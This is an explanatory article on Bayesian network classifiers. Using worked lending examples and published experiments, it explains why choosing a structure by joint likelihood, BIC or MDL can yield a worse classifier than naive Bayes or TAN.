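# Why choosing a model by likelihood can produce a worse classifier

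## How a probability model becomes a classifier, and how its structure is scored

In machine learning, a classifier is a rule that assigns a case to one of several classes, such as labeling a loan application "will default" or "will repay". One way to build a classifier is to fit a probability model to all the variables, including the class, and then compute the most probable class of each new case. One such model can describe the data better than another but predict the class worse.

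*Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Friedman, Geiger and Goldszmidt, 1997) describes this problem for Bayesian networks, a family of models in which a graph shows which variables depend directly on which. Bayesian network classifiers are still used. Several of the current software packages reviewed in *A Guide to Bayesian Networks Software Packages for Structure and Parameter Learning* (Gaudillo, Astrologo and colleagues, 2025) include them, and *Structure-Aware Robust Counterfactual Explanations via Conditional Gaussian Network Classifiers* (Liao, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) uses them to find the smallest change to a case that would reverse a decision.

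### From a graph to a prediction

Suppose a lender records each past borrower's age (young or old), income (low or high) and default status (yes or no). Default status is the class, C, and age and income are the attributes, X1 and X2. A real lender would have many more attributes, up to Xn.

A full table of joint probabilities for three two-valued variables has eight entries, and the number doubles with each further variable. A Bayesian network replaces the big table with several small ones. Its structure is a graph of arrows without cycles, with one node for each variable. An arrow from age to income makes age a parent of income, and income a child of age. Its parameters are the entries of the small tables, one table per variable, which give the variable's probabilities for every combination of its parents' values. The joint probability is the product of the matching entries:

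P(X1, …, Xn) = P(X1 | parents of X1) × … × P(Xn | parents of Xn)

The arrows that are missing carry the assumptions, because each variable is independent of its non-descendants given its parents. Suppose the lender draws age → income → default. Then

P(age, income, default) = P(age) × P(income | age) × P(default | income)

and the lender has assumed that, among borrowers of the same income, age makes no difference to the risk of default.

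To classify a new applicant, the lender computes the probability of each class given the attributes and picks the larger:

P(c | x1, …, xn) = P(c, x1, …, xn) / [sum of P(c′, x1, …, xn) over all classes c′]

The denominator is the same for every class, so comparing the joint probabilities is enough. Any factor that does not involve the class cancels. In the lender's chain, P(age) and P(income | age) cancel, leaving only P(default | income), so the classifier ignores age.

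The variables that survive this cancellation form the Markov blanket of the class: its parents, its children and its children's other parents. *A Tutorial on Learning With Bayesian Networks* (Heckerman, 2020) gives an example of the last group from credit-card fraud. Fraud influences whether someone has just bought petrol or jewellery with the card, and jewellery purchases also depend on the card holder's age and sex. No arrow links age or sex to fraud, and P(age) and P(sex) cancel. But the probability table for jewellery purchases stays because it includes fraud, and it also includes age and sex. How suspicious a jewellery purchase is therefore depends on the card holder's age and sex.

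### Naive Bayes and its relatives

The simplest classifier of this kind is naive Bayes. An arrow runs from the class to every attribute and there are no other arrows, which gives

P(c, x1, …, xn) = P(c) × P(x1 | c) × … × P(xn | c)

Within each class, the model treats the attributes as independent. This is plainly false of most data; Friedman and colleagues remark that it seems odd to assess a loan while ignoring the correlations between age, education and income. The model can also count the same evidence twice. If low income and little schooling tend to go together, knowing that a borrower has one makes the other less informative, but naive Bayes counts both in full.

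An augmented naive Bayes keeps all the arrows from the class and adds some between attributes. Tree-augmented naive Bayes, or TAN, restricts these additions so that each attribute has at most one parent besides the class. If the lender adds education as a third attribute, TAN lets income depend on default and age, or on default and education, but not on all three. This restriction makes it easy to find the structure with the highest joint likelihood, though that structure may not give the best classifier. The algorithm of Friedman and colleagues measures how much information each pair of attributes gives about each other within a class, then links the attributes into the tree with the largest total. Its running time grows only with the square of the number of attributes.

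An unrestricted network has no reserved place for the class, which can have parents, children, both or neither.

| Structure | Parents of the class | Parents of an attribute | Markov blanket of the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | none | the class | every attribute |
| TAN | none | the class and at most one attribute | every attribute |
| Augmented naive Bayes | none | the class and any attributes, without cycles | every attribute |
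| Unrestricted network | any | any | depends on the graph; possibly very few attributes |

### Three ways to measure a model

Suppose the lender has records of 100 loans, 20 of which ended in default. Of the 20 defaulters, 12 were young and 14 had a low income. Of the 80 borrowers who repaid, 24 were young and 16 had a low income. A naive Bayes model that uses these frequencies as its probabilities has P(default) = 0.2, P(young | default) = 0.6, P(low income | default) = 0.7, P(young | repaid) = 0.3 and P(low income | repaid) = 0.2.

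Three new borrowers arrive, and the lender later learns how each loan ended. For the first borrower, the joint probability of the attributes and default is 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.084, and the joint probability of the attributes and repayment is 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.048. The probability of default given the attributes is therefore 0.084 / (0.084 + 0.048), or 0.636.

| Borrower | Actual outcome | Joint probability with default | Joint probability with repayment | Probability of the actual outcome given the attributes | Prediction |
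|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young, low income | default | 0.084 | 0.048 | 0.636 | default |
| Old, high income | repaid | 0.024 | 0.448 | 0.949 | repaid |
| Old, low income | default | 0.056 | 0.112 | 0.333 | repaid |

The joint log-likelihood (LL) adds up, over all the cases, the log of the probability that the model gives to the attributes and class together. With natural logarithms, it is log 0.084 + log 0.448 + log 0.056 = −2.48 − 0.80 − 2.88 = −6.16. Values nearer zero are better.

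The conditional log-likelihood (CLL) is the sum of the log-probabilities of the class given the attributes. Here it is log 0.636 + log 0.949 + log 0.333 = −0.45 − 0.05 − 1.10 = −1.60. The difference between the two sums, −4.56, is the log-probability of the attributes alone.

Accuracy is the share of new cases whose class the model predicts correctly, here two out of three, and error is one minus accuracy. Accuracy is a much coarser measure than CLL. If a different model raised the third borrower's probability of default from 0.333 to 0.49, CLL would improve by about 0.39 but accuracy would stay the same. A further increase to 0.51 would barely change CLL but would make the prediction correct.

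### Filling in the tables

For a fixed structure, the parameters that maximise LL are simply the observed frequencies. To see why, regroup the sum for the lender's 100 training records. Write θ for P(young | default). Each of the 12 young defaulters adds log θ to LL and each of the 8 old ones adds log(1 − θ), so θ enters the sum only through

12 log θ + 8 log(1 − θ)

The slope of this expression is 12/θ − 8/(1 − θ), which is zero at θ = 12/20 = 0.6. There the expression equals −13.46, against −13.86 at θ = 0.5 and −13.91 at θ = 0.7. The same argument applies to every row of every table, and since no two rows share a parameter, each row has its maximum independently of the others:

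best P(value | parents' values) = (cases with that value and those parents' values) / (cases with those parents' values)

So the learner only has to count. The regrouping also splits LL into one term per variable. For the 100 loans and the naive Bayes structure, the table for default contributes −50.04, the table for age −62.33 and the table for income −52.25, for a total of −164.62.

### Why likelihood alone adds arrows, and what the usual scores subtract

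Suppose the lender considers adding an arrow from age to income. The income table then needs separate rows for young and old borrowers within each class. Both rows could repeat the original numbers, so the best achievable LL cannot fall. In practice it nearly always rises, because two groups in a finite sample hardly ever show exactly the same frequency, even if age and income are unrelated. Choosing a structure by LL alone therefore favours the complete graph, in which an arrow joins every pair of variables. The tables of such a graph grow exponentially with the number of variables, so many rows are based on only a handful of cases. The model then overfits, meaning that it fits the training data closely but predicts new data badly.

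The standard remedy is to charge for parameters. Kitson, Constantinou and colleagues (2021), in *A survey of Bayesian Network structure learning*, give the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) as

BIC = LL − (log N / 2) × F

where N is the number of cases and F the number of free parameters. A variable with r possible values and q combinations of parents' values contributes (r − 1) × q to F. The minimum description length (MDL) score is the same quantity with the sign reversed, so that lower is better. It comes from the idea of compressing the data: with logarithms to base 2, −LL is the number of bits that it takes to encode the records using the model, and each parameter costs half of log N bits to write down.

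Suppose that in the loan example, 9 of the 12 young defaulters and 5 of the 8 old defaulters have a low income. Among those who repaid, 6 of the 24 young borrowers and 10 of the 56 old borrowers do. Adding the arrow from age to income then improves the income term from −52.25 to −51.81, a gain of 0.44. It also raises the number of free parameters from five to seven, and with N = 100, BIC subtracts 2.30 for each one. BIC falls from −176.13 to −180.30, so the lender leaves the arrow out.

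The other common score is the marginal likelihood, the probability of the data under a structure, averaged over all possible parameter values. The average gives more weight to values that were more plausible before the data came in. LL uses only the best-fitting values. Suppose three borrowers have incomes that are low, low and high. The best-fitting probability of a low income is 2/3, which gives this sequence a probability of 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/3, or about 0.148. Averaging over all values from 0 to 1 with equal weight gives a probability of only 1/12, or about 0.083.

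Predicting each borrower's income from the ones before and multiplying the probabilities also gives 1/12. The probabilities are 1/2 for the first low income, 2/3 for the second, and 1/4 for the high one. Heckerman points out that this holds in general, so the structure with the highest marginal likelihood is the one whose successive predictions of whole records, attributes and class together, have the highest total log-probability.

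For discrete variables the average has an exact formula, usually used in the form of the BDeu score (Bayesian Dirichlet equivalent uniform). The user chooses a number of imaginary cases, called the "equivalent sample size", and the score spreads them evenly over the cells of each table before adding the real counts. The example above is BDeu with two imaginary cases. MDL approximates the negative logarithm of the marginal likelihood, according to *Exact Learning Augmented Naive Bayes Classifier* (Sugahara and Ueno, 2021), so the two scores are more closely related than their formulas suggest.

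### One term per variable, and why search depends on it

LL, BIC and the logarithm of BDeu are all decomposable, meaning that each is a sum with one term per variable, and each term depends only on the counts for that variable and its parents. This is very useful in practice because there are so many structures to compare. In their survey, Kitson and colleagues count 25 possible graphs without cycles for three variables, 29,281 for five and about 790 billion for eight.

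The most common search method, hill-climbing, usually starts from a graph with no arrows. At each step it tries every addition, removal or reversal of an arrow, makes the change that raises the score most, and stops when no change raises it. With a decomposable score, adding or removing an arrow changes one term and reversing an arrow changes two, so the algorithm can reuse all the other terms from the previous step. In the loan example, adding the arrow from age to income left the terms for default and age unchanged.

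Hill-climbing can stop at a structure that no single change improves, even though a better one exists. Finding a structure guaranteed to be the best is NP-hard, so no known method runs in a manageable time on every large problem. *The Complexity of Bayesian Network Learning* (2026) notes that the problem stays NP-hard even when the network must be a chain of variables.

CLL does not decompose. The model computes the conditional probability by dividing the joint probability by a sum over the classes, and each term in that sum is a product of entries from several tables. The logarithm of this sum does not split into separate terms, so the best values for one table depend on the values in the others and can't be found by counting. The learner has to improve the parameters step by step with a numerical optimiser, as Torrijos, Alfaro and colleagues (2025) explain in *Federated Learning with Discriminative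 Naive Bayes Classifier*. A structure search that did this in full would have to run the optimiser again for every graph it considered.

### Generative and discriminative learning

The choice between LL and CLL is one case of the choice between generative and discriminative learning. Generative learning fits the joint distribution of attributes and class, and derives the class probabilities from it. Discriminative learning fits only the distribution of the class given the attributes, or directly learns a rule that makes few errors. A textbook, *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025), compares the generative approach to telling German from Portuguese by learning to speak both languages, and the discriminative approach to looking for features that differ between them. The generative approach takes more work, but its model can flag a case that resembles nothing in the training data,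 which a model of only the class given the attributes cannot do.

The distinction concerns the aim of the fitting more than the form of the model. Ng and Jordan (2001) stress in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* that the same family of models can be fitted to maximize the joint likelihood, to maximize the conditional likelihood or to minimize the number of training errors. Their example is naive Bayes and logistic regression. Logistic regression models the logarithm of the odds between two classes as a weighted sum of the attributes, and so does naive Bayes when the attributes are two-valued. Naive Bayes calculates its weights from the attribute frequencies within each class, while logistic regression adjusts its weights until the class predictions fit best.

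For a Bayesian network, the choice applies separately to the parameters and the structure, and the two answers can differ. A learner can compare structures by CLL and still fill in each one's probability tables by counting, which avoids numerical optimisation. Ordinary structure learning by BIC or BDeu is generative for both structure and parameters. Friedman and colleagues call it unsupervised because it does not distinguish the class from the attributes. In the lender's example, the score treats the column for default the same way as the columns for age and income.

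## The case that joint likelihood measures the wrong thing

Friedman and colleagues learned unrestricted networks with the MDL score, used them as classifiers, and found that some did far worse than naive Bayes. They blamed the score because it measures how well a network predicts every variable, while a classifier has to predict only one.

### Splitting the log-likelihood

The probability of a complete record is the probability of its attributes times the probability of its class given those attributes:

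P(c, x1, …, xn) = P(c | x1, …, xn) × P(x1, …, xn)

Taking logarithms and adding up over all the records gives

LL = CLL + log-likelihood of the attributes alone

For the lender's three new borrowers, the joint log likelihood of −6.16 is the sum of −1.60 for the outcomes given the attributes and −4.56 for the attributes themselves. Only the first part bears on classification, because the lender compares the probabilities of default and repayment given the attributes and picks the larger. The second part measures how well the model predicts how many applicants are young, how many have low incomes, and how often the two go together. The lender already knows an applicant's age and income from the form when it has to make a prediction.

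The second part also grows with the number of attributes. With n two-valued attributes there are 2^n possible combinations, so the typical combination has a very small probability. If all combinations are equally likely, each record contributes −0.69 × n, which is −6.9 for 10 attributes and −25.0 for 36. The class part contributes only −0.69 per record when a model gives each of two classes a probability of one half, however many attributes there are. With 36 attributes, a 3% improvement in the attribute part would outweigh a change that halved the probability of the correct class in every record. Friedman and colleagues conclude that a network can be quite wrong about the class without much effect on its score.

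Size alone does not prove this, however. If the attribute part were −25.0 per record for every candidate structure, it would not affect their ranking at all. What matters is the difference between two candidates, A and B:

LL(A) − LL(B) = [CLL(A) − CLL(B)] + [attribute part of A − attribute part of B]

LL prefers the candidate with the worse CLL only when the second bracket has the opposite sign to the first and is larger in magnitude. In some families of networks the second bracket is always zero. Kontkanen, Myllymäki and Tirri (2001), in *Classifier Learning with Supervised Marginal Likelihood*, describe a family in which the class has parents but no children and all the candidates have the same arrows between attributes. The attribute part is therefore constant, so the joint score and the class score pick the same structure. This is a special case, and Geiger (1992), in *An entropy-based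 learning algorithm of Bayesian conditional trees*, criticises earlier researchers for assuming that the attribute part stays constant even when the arrows between attributes change, an assumption with "no mathematical or methodological justification".

The number of attributes matters indirectly, because it limits how much the attribute part of the log likelihood can vary. With two equally common classes, a perfect model has a CLL of 0 per record and an even guess has −0.69, so two structures that do no worse than guessing can differ in CLL by at most 0.69. The attribute part can differ by much more. Suppose that 36 two-valued attributes are all copies of a single coin toss unrelated to the class. A structure that links them in a chain then has a log likelihood 35 × 0.69, or about 24, higher per record than naive Bayes, but it predicts the class no better.

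The attribute part can still help to fill in the probability tables, because the same tables determine both parts, but it has no effect on the prediction once the tables are complete. Heckerman and Meek (1997), in *Models and Selection Criteria for Regression and Classification*, show this for a naive Bayes model with a two-valued class and three two-valued attributes. For almost all parameter values, the distribution of the attributes alone restricts what the tables can be, so even records without a class carry information about how to classify. They nevertheless recommend choosing a structure for classification by a "local" criterion, one that concentrates on how well the attributes predict the class.

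### What an arrow between two attributes adds

For an augmented naive Bayes, the gain in LL from an extra arrow has an exact formula. Start from naive Bayes and add an arrow from X1 to X2. Only the table for X2 changes. With the observed frequencies, written P̂, as the parameters, each record's contribution goes from log P̂(x2 | c) to log P̂(x2 | x1, c). The gain is therefore

sum over the records of log [P̂(x2 | x1, c) / P̂(x2 | c)]

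Multiplying the top and bottom of the fraction by P̂(x1 | c) gives

sum over the records of log [P̂(x1, x2 | c) / (P̂(x1 | c) × P̂(x2 | c))]

The average of this quantity over the records is the conditional mutual information of X1 and X2 given C, written I(X1; X2 | C). It measures how much each attribute reveals about the other once the class is known, and it is zero if the two are independent within every class. With N records,

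gain in LL = N × I(X1; X2 | C)

If X2 already has other attributes as parents, the information is conditional on those as well.

In the loan data, adding the arrow from age to income raised LL by 0.44 over 100 loans, so the mutual information of age and income given default is 0.0044 per loan. CLL rises by only 0.11, from −39.65 to −39.54, when the lender recomputes the class probabilities with the new table. The other three quarters of the gain in LL come from a better description of which ages and incomes occur together.

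In general,

change in CLL = N × I(X1; X2 | C) − change in the attribute part

The first term on the right comes from simple counts, but the last does not, because the attribute part, like CLL, does not decompose. Geiger says this is why minimising uncertainty about the class does not lead to a workable algorithm. CLL can even fall, or the two terms can cancel completely, as they do for the copied coin tosses, where each arrow adds 0.69 per record to LL and nothing to CLL.

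*Dynamic Bayesian Multinets* (Bilmes, 2000), a paper on speech recognition, suggests an approximate correction that subtracts the information the two attributes carry about each other when the class is unknown. This favours pairs that are more closely related within the classes than across the data as a whole. A strong relationship that is the same in every class is no longer enough to rank a pair first.

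### How TAN finds its tree

The formula also explains how TAN is built. The LL of a TAN structure is the LL of naive Bayes plus N × I(Xi; Xj | C) for each arrow between attributes. The naive Bayes part is the same for every tree, so the tree with the highest LL is the one whose arrows have the largest total information. Finding it is a standard problem in graph theory, the maximum spanning tree. The algorithm of Friedman and colleagues has four steps:

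1. For each pair of attributes, calculate the mutual information given the class, and use it as the weight of a link between them.
2. Choose the set of links that connects all the attributes without forming a loop and has the largest total weight.
3. Pick any attribute as the root and point all the links away from it.
4. Add an arrow from the class to every attribute.

One way to do the second step is to add links from heaviest to lightest, skipping any that would close a loop. Suppose the lender finds a weight of 0.060 for income and education, 0.030 for age and education, and 0.004 for age and income. The lender adds the first two links and skips the third, which would close a loop. For 100 loans, this raises LL by 100 × (0.060 + 0.030), or 9.0. The choice of root doesn't affect LL, because mutual information is symmetric.

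The method measures 630 pairs of attributes instead of searching through the about 10^53 ways to connect 36 attributes in a tree. It goes back to Chow and Liu, who in 1968 built a separate tree for each handwritten digit and cut the error rate to about half that of naive Bayes. Geiger adapted it to a single tree shared by all the classes. He described fitting the joint distribution as a "practical substitute" for reducing the error rate, and said it was unclear whether it was the best one available.

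TAN therefore still maximises joint likelihood, and does so exactly, within a family where every attribute must remain a child of the class. Its weights do not measure whether a link helps to separate the classes. Narasimhan and Bilmes (2005), in *A submodular-supermodular procedure with applications to discriminative structure learning*, construct a case in which the algorithm picks a strong link that is identical in both classes and misses a weaker one that distinguishes them.

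### The experiment on 25 data sets

Friedman and colleagues compared unrestricted networks with naive Bayes on 25 data sets, 23 from the public repository at the University of California, Irvine, and two artificial. They divided numerical attributes into ranges and removed records with missing values. They chose each unrestricted network by a greedy hill-climbing search using the MDL score. They measured accuracy on separate test records for the larger data sets. For the smaller ones, they split the data into five parts and tested on each part in turn.

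The unrestricted networks were significantly better than naive Bayes on six data sets and significantly worse on six. According to Friedman and colleagues, all the data sets with poor results had more than 15 attributes. Friedman and Goldszmidt's *Building Classifiers using Bayesian Networks* (1996), an earlier version of the paper, gives the accuracies for 22 of the data sets. The table shows five of these data sets, with accuracies in percent. "Raw" means the probability tables contain the observed frequencies, as they do for the unrestricted networks. "Smoothed" means the researchers adjusted those frequencies to avoid zeros.

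| Data set | Attributes | Classes | Naive Bayes | Unrestricted network | TAN, raw | TAN, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| soybean-large | 35 | 19 | 91.29 | 58.54 | 58.17 | 92.17 |
| satimage | 36 | 6 | 81.75 | 59.20 | 77.55 | 87.20 |
| waveform-21 | 21 | 3 | 77.89 | 69.45 | 75.38 | 78.38 |
| vehicle | 18 | 4 | 58.28 | 61.00 | 67.86 | 69.63 |
| chess | 36 | 2 | 87.15 | 95.59 | 92.40 | 92.31 |

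The worst failures were on soybean-large and satimage, where accuracy fell by 33 and 23 percentage points. The search worked as intended, finding a network with a better MDL score than naive Bayes on every data set. But Friedman and colleagues found that in the networks for these two data sets, the Markov blanket of the class contained only five attributes, so the classifiers ignored the other 30 in soybean-large and the other 31 in satimage.

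Leaving out attributes evidently removed useful evidence here, although it is harmless when they add nothing to the ones that remain, and can help by removing noise. The formula for the gain in LL suggests how this happened. An arrow from the class to an attribute that already has parents raises LL by N times the information that the attribute and the class share *given those parents*. In satimage, the attributes are brightness readings from neighbouring points in a satellite image, which predict one another well. Once a reading has its neighbours as parents, the class may add little information about it, even if many such small additions would together improve the classification. MDL also penalizes every arrow, and the penalty is large for an arrow from a class with many values. Friedman and colleagues themselves attribute the missing attributes to this penalty. The results on the two data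 sets are therefore evidence against MDL as a whole, and do not isolate the effect of the attribute part of LL.

A large number of attributes is also not enough to cause failure. Chess has as many attributes as satimage, yet on chess the unrestricted network beat naive Bayes by more than eight points and smoothed TAN by more than three.

Cheng and Greiner (1999), in *Comparing Bayesian Network Classifiers*, found poor results under the opposite conditions, with few attributes and no likelihood score. They learned networks by testing which variables were independent of one another. On two of their eight data sets, Nursery with eight attributes and Car with six, the unrestricted network was less accurate than naive Bayes because the algorithm had dropped some of the links to the class. They attributed this to the algorithm treating the class like any other variable and so missing weak dependencies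 that mattered for prediction. The same explanation would fit the results on soybean-large and satimage.

### TAN as a remedy, and the effect of smoothing

Friedman and colleagues propose TAN, which makes the class a parent of every attribute. All the attributes are therefore in the class's Markov blanket and can affect the prediction. The number of links is fixed in advance, so no penalty is needed to decide when to stop adding them. With smoothed tables, TAN was more accurate than naive Bayes on most of the data sets and competitive with C4.5, a leading program for learning decision trees. Some of the gains over naive Bayes were large, such as 11 points on the vehicle data set.

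Smoothing explains much of this success. Without it, a single observed frequency of zero rules out a class regardless of the other attributes, because the classifier multiplies probabilities. Zeros are more likely in TAN than in naive Bayes because TAN divides the records by another attribute as well as by class. Soybean-large has fewer than 30 records per class even before that division. Friedman and colleagues therefore added five imaginary records to each row of a table, distributed according to the attribute's overall frequencies. For example, 30% of the lender's borrowers have low incomes. If none of the three borrowers in a row had a low income, smoothing would raise the estimate from 0 to (0 + 5 × 0.3) / (3 + 5), or about 0.19.

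They smoothed TAN but not the unrestricted networks, so the comparison was uneven. On soybean-large, TAN with raw frequencies scored 58.17%, almost the same as the unrestricted network, although TAN used all 35 attributes. Smoothing alone raised its score to 92.17%. We therefore can't conclude that the small Markov blanket caused the unrestricted network's poor result on this data set. It is a more plausible explanation on satimage, where TAN with raw frequencies still scored 18 points higher than the unrestricted network.

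*Learning Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Acid, de Campos and Castellano, 2005) called it a "commonly held opinion" that unrestricted networks learned by score and search make poor classifiers. *On the Classification Performance of TAN and General Bayesian Networks* (Madden, 2009) tested that opinion by repeating the comparison on 26 data sets with the same smoothing for every method. Unrestricted networks learned by greedy MDL search were now significantly better than naive Bayes on nine data sets and worse on one. With a different search method and the BDeu score, they were better on eleven and worse on one. When Madden went back to raw frequencies, both the unrestricted networks and TAN lost most of their advantage. Replacing only the zeros with very small probabilities gave results close to those with full smoothing.

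Madden's result removes most of the support that the six-to-six count gave to the argument against joint likelihood. It shows that the networks a joint score picks usually beat naive Bayes, but not that they are the best classifiers available. Studies small enough to score every candidate give better evidence on this point, because a poor search cannot explain their results. *On Supervised Selection of Bayesian Networks* (Kontkanen, Silander and colleagues, 1999) used 18 data sets and scored every structure obtained by removing arrows from naive Bayes. It also averaged over the parameters, which avoids zero probabilities. The structures with the highest marginal likelihood were still mediocre classifiers compared with those chosen by how well they predicted the class. *On searching for optimal classifiers among Bayesian networks* (Cowell, 2001) used simulations over all possible networks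 of four and five variables and also concluded that marginal likelihood is a poor guide.

### Parity: a failure of the search

Friedman and colleagues also tried a greedy MDL search over all augmented naive Bayes networks, as a compromise between TAN and unrestricted networks. This improved on unrestricted networks and beat TAN on some data sets. The search added few arrows on smaller data sets, and none on an artificial data set generated from a parity function.

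A parity function depends on whether a count is odd or even. Suppose there are three attributes, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the class is "odd" if an odd number of them are 1. All three together determine the class, but any two of them give no information about it, so naive Bayes does no better than chance.

The search stops there because the gain from any single arrow is too small to outweigh the penalty for its extra parameters. Within the class "odd", knowing the first attribute does not help to predict the second, because the third can always make the total odd. The same is true of every pair of attributes in both classes, so the mutual information given the class, which determines the gain, is zero apart from chance variation in the sample.

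Adding two arrows together, from the first two attributes to the third, makes the third attribute's value certain given those two and the class. With 100 records, LL rises by 100 × 0.693, or 69.3. The penalty for the six extra parameters is 13.8, so the score improves by 55.5. The classifier also goes from chance accuracy to making no errors. The whole gain is in CLL, because all eight attribute combinations are equally likely under both structures and so the attribute part of LL does not change. The joint score ranks the perfect classifier far above naive Bayes, but a search that adds one arrow at a time never reaches it. TAN cannot represent that classifier because it allows the third attribute only one parent besides the class.

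## Two worked examples of a better description that classifies worse

In the parity problem, the joint score ranked the better classifier first, but the search failed to find it. The two examples below rule out a poor search as the cause of worse classification, because each has few enough useful structures to compare them all. They also rule out sampling error, because the probability tables contain the true population probabilities. In both examples, classes 0 and 1 are equally likely, and the learner starts from naive Bayes and may add one arrow between two attributes.

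This section uses base-2 logarithms, so LL and CLL are in bits per case. Assigning probability 1/2 to each of two classes gives a CLL of −1 bit. The class log-loss is CLL with the sign reversed, so a lower log-loss is better.

### Example 1: the irrelevant pair

The example has four binary attributes. X1 is a fair coin toss, and X2 copies it with probability 0.95. Both are independent of the class C. X3 is another fair coin toss, and X4 equals X3 XOR C with probability 0.8, so X4 usually matches X3 in class 0 and differs from it in class 1.

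Each attribute taken alone is equally likely to be 0 or 1 in either class. Naive Bayes therefore assigns both classes equal probability in every case and is right half the time.

The gain in LL from an arrow is the mutual information of the two attributes given the class. Without the arrow X1 → X2, the model gives either value of X2 a probability of 0.5. With the arrow, the value that occurs has a probability of 0.95 in 95% of cases and 0.05 in the rest, so

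gain from X1 → X2 = 0.95 × log(0.95/0.5) + 0.05 × log(0.05/0.5) = 0.880 − 0.166 = 0.714 bits

gain from X3 → X4 = 0.8 × log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.5) = 0.542 − 0.264 = 0.278 bits

| Arrows added | LL | CLL | Attribute part | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | −5.000 | −1.000 | −4.000 | 50% |
| X1 → X2 | −4.286 | −1.000 | −3.286 | 50% |
| X3 → X4 | −4.722 | −0.722 | −4.000 | 80% |
| both | −4.008 | −0.722 | −3.286 | 80% |

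If only one arrow is allowed, LL selects X1 → X2, and the classifier still has to guess. CLL selects X3 → X4, which gives 80% accuracy, the best possible with these attributes. The same formula gives both gains in LL, so LL scores the irrelevant pair higher whenever X2 copies X1 with a probability above 0.8.

BIC makes the same choice as LL. Either arrow increases the number of rows in one table from two to four, which adds two free parameters and a total penalty of log N bits. Because the penalty is the same for both arrows, it cannot change their order. If the sample frequencies matched the true probabilities exactly, X3 → X4 would improve the BIC score from 14 cases on, when its gain is 3.89 bits and its penalty 3.81. X1 → X2 would do so with even fewer cases. Without the limit of one arrow, BIC would therefore accept both even in small samples.

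*On the Optimality of the Simple Bayesian Classifier under Zero-One Loss* (Domingos and Pazzani, 1997) reports an experiment similar to Example 1. The class was the exclusive-or of two attributes, and six other attributes were irrelevant. Merging the pair with the strongest dependence given the class into one attribute, with a separate value for each combination, raised accuracy from 46.1% to 100%. Apart from smoothing, merging two attributes gives the same predictions as adding an arrow between them. In this experiment the most dependent pair was the useful one, whereas Example 1 adds a useless pair that is more dependent.

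Bilmes proposed subtracting the information that two attributes carry about each other when the class is unknown, and this correction also solves Example 1. X1 and X2 are as closely related when the class is unknown as when it is known, so their score is 0.714 − 0.714 = 0. X3 and X4 are unrelated until the class is known, so their score stays at 0.278.

### The same conflict inside TAN

A limit of one arrow in total is artificial. TAN would find both useful links in Example 1, because a tree over four attributes has room for three links. Narasimhan and Bilmes constructed an example with three two-valued attributes, where a tree has room for only two of the three possible links, so it must leave one out.

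In this example, X1 and X2 agree 75% of the time in both classes. X2 and X3 agree 81% of the time in class 1 and 69% in class 2. X1 and X3 agree 75% of the time in class 1 and 50% in class 2. Each attribute alone is uninformative, so naive Bayes again does no better than chance. Linking these pairs gains 0.189, 0.204 and 0.094 bits respectively, so the three possible trees have the following totals.

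| Links in the tree | Gain in LL over naive Bayes | Error |
|---|---|---|
| X1–X2 and X2–X3 | 0.393 | 43.8% |
| X2–X3 and X1–X3 | 0.298 | 40.6% |
| X1–X2 and X1–X3 | 0.283 | 37.5% |

The order by LL is exactly the reverse of the order by accuracy. Narasimhan and Bilmes compare the first two trees and call the second optimal because Bilmes's correction selects it. But by the probabilities they list, the third tree has an error of 37.5%, the same as a model with no restrictions. The third tree contains the link X1–X2, which gives no information about the class but does no harm in itself. The tree with the highest LL classifies badly because it has X2–X3 instead of X1–X3.

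### Example 2: the double-counted evidence

In Example 1 the wrong arrow was merely useless. An arrow can also make a classifier worse, even when it represents a real dependence and all its probabilities are correct.

Suppose the lender receives a credit report, A, with two entries, S and U. S matches the class with probability 0.8, and U is a fair coin toss independent of the class and S. The lender also has a second opinion, B, which matches the class with probability 0.7 and is independent of A given the class. A clerical error adds two more attributes to the records, A′ and B′, which are exact copies of A and B.

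Observing S multiplies the odds of the class S indicates by 0.8/0.2 = 4. Observing B multiplies the odds of the class B indicates by 0.7/0.3 = 2.33. U doesn't change the odds. When S and B disagree, the correct odds in favor of the class S indicates are therefore 4/2.33 = 1.71, so the best rule is always to follow S, which is right 80% of the time.

Naive Bayes treats the copies as new evidence and squares both factors. Its odds in favor of S are 16/5.44 = 2.94. These odds are too high, but they are correctly above 1, so naive Bayes still makes the best decision in every case.

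When we add the arrow A → A′, the table for A′ makes its value certain once A is known, so A′ no longer affects the prediction. The model now counts S once, as it should, but still counts B twice, so the odds in favor of S fall to 4/5.44 = 0.73. The classifier therefore follows B whenever S and B disagree, and its accuracy falls to 70%.

| Arrows added | Odds in favor of S when B disagrees | LL | Class log-loss | Accuracy |
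|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2.94 | −6.206 | 0.775 | 80% |
| A → A′ | 0.73 | −4.485 | 0.716 | 70% |
| B → B′ | 6.86 | −5.325 | 0.800 | 80% |
| both | 1.71 | −3.603 | 0.645 | 80% |

Adding an arrow from an attribute to its exact copy raises LL by all the uncertainty that remained about the copy. For A → A′ the gain is 0.722 bits for S and 1 bit for U, or 1.722 in total. For B → B′ the gain is 0.881 bits. Choosing by LL therefore adds A → A′, which lowers accuracy by ten points. With both arrows the model is exactly right, and accuracy returns to 80%.

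### Why conditional likelihood also picks the harmful arrow

Choosing by CLL gave the right answer in Example 1, but not here. Adding A → A′ lowers the lender's class log-loss from 0.775 to 0.716, while adding B → B′ instead raises it to 0.800. A learner allowed to add one arrow therefore ends up with the same 70% classifier whether it judges the arrow by CLL or LL.

The next table shows how log-loss can improve while accuracy falls. It groups the cases by which of S and B is right, and lists the probability each model gives to the true class.

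| Which source is right | Share of cases | Naive Bayes | With A → A′ | With both arrows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both | 56% | 0.989 | 0.956 | 0.903 |
| only S | 24% | 0.746 | 0.424 | 0.632 |
| only B | 14% | 0.254 | 0.576 | 0.368 |
| neither | 6% | 0.011 | 0.044 | 0.097 |

Naive Bayes is far too confident when S and B agree. In the 6% of cases where both are wrong, it gives the true class a probability of about 1%, a log-loss of 6.46 bits per case. These cases account for half of its total log-loss. The arrow A → A′ reduces that confidence, and the loss per case falls to 4.51 bits.

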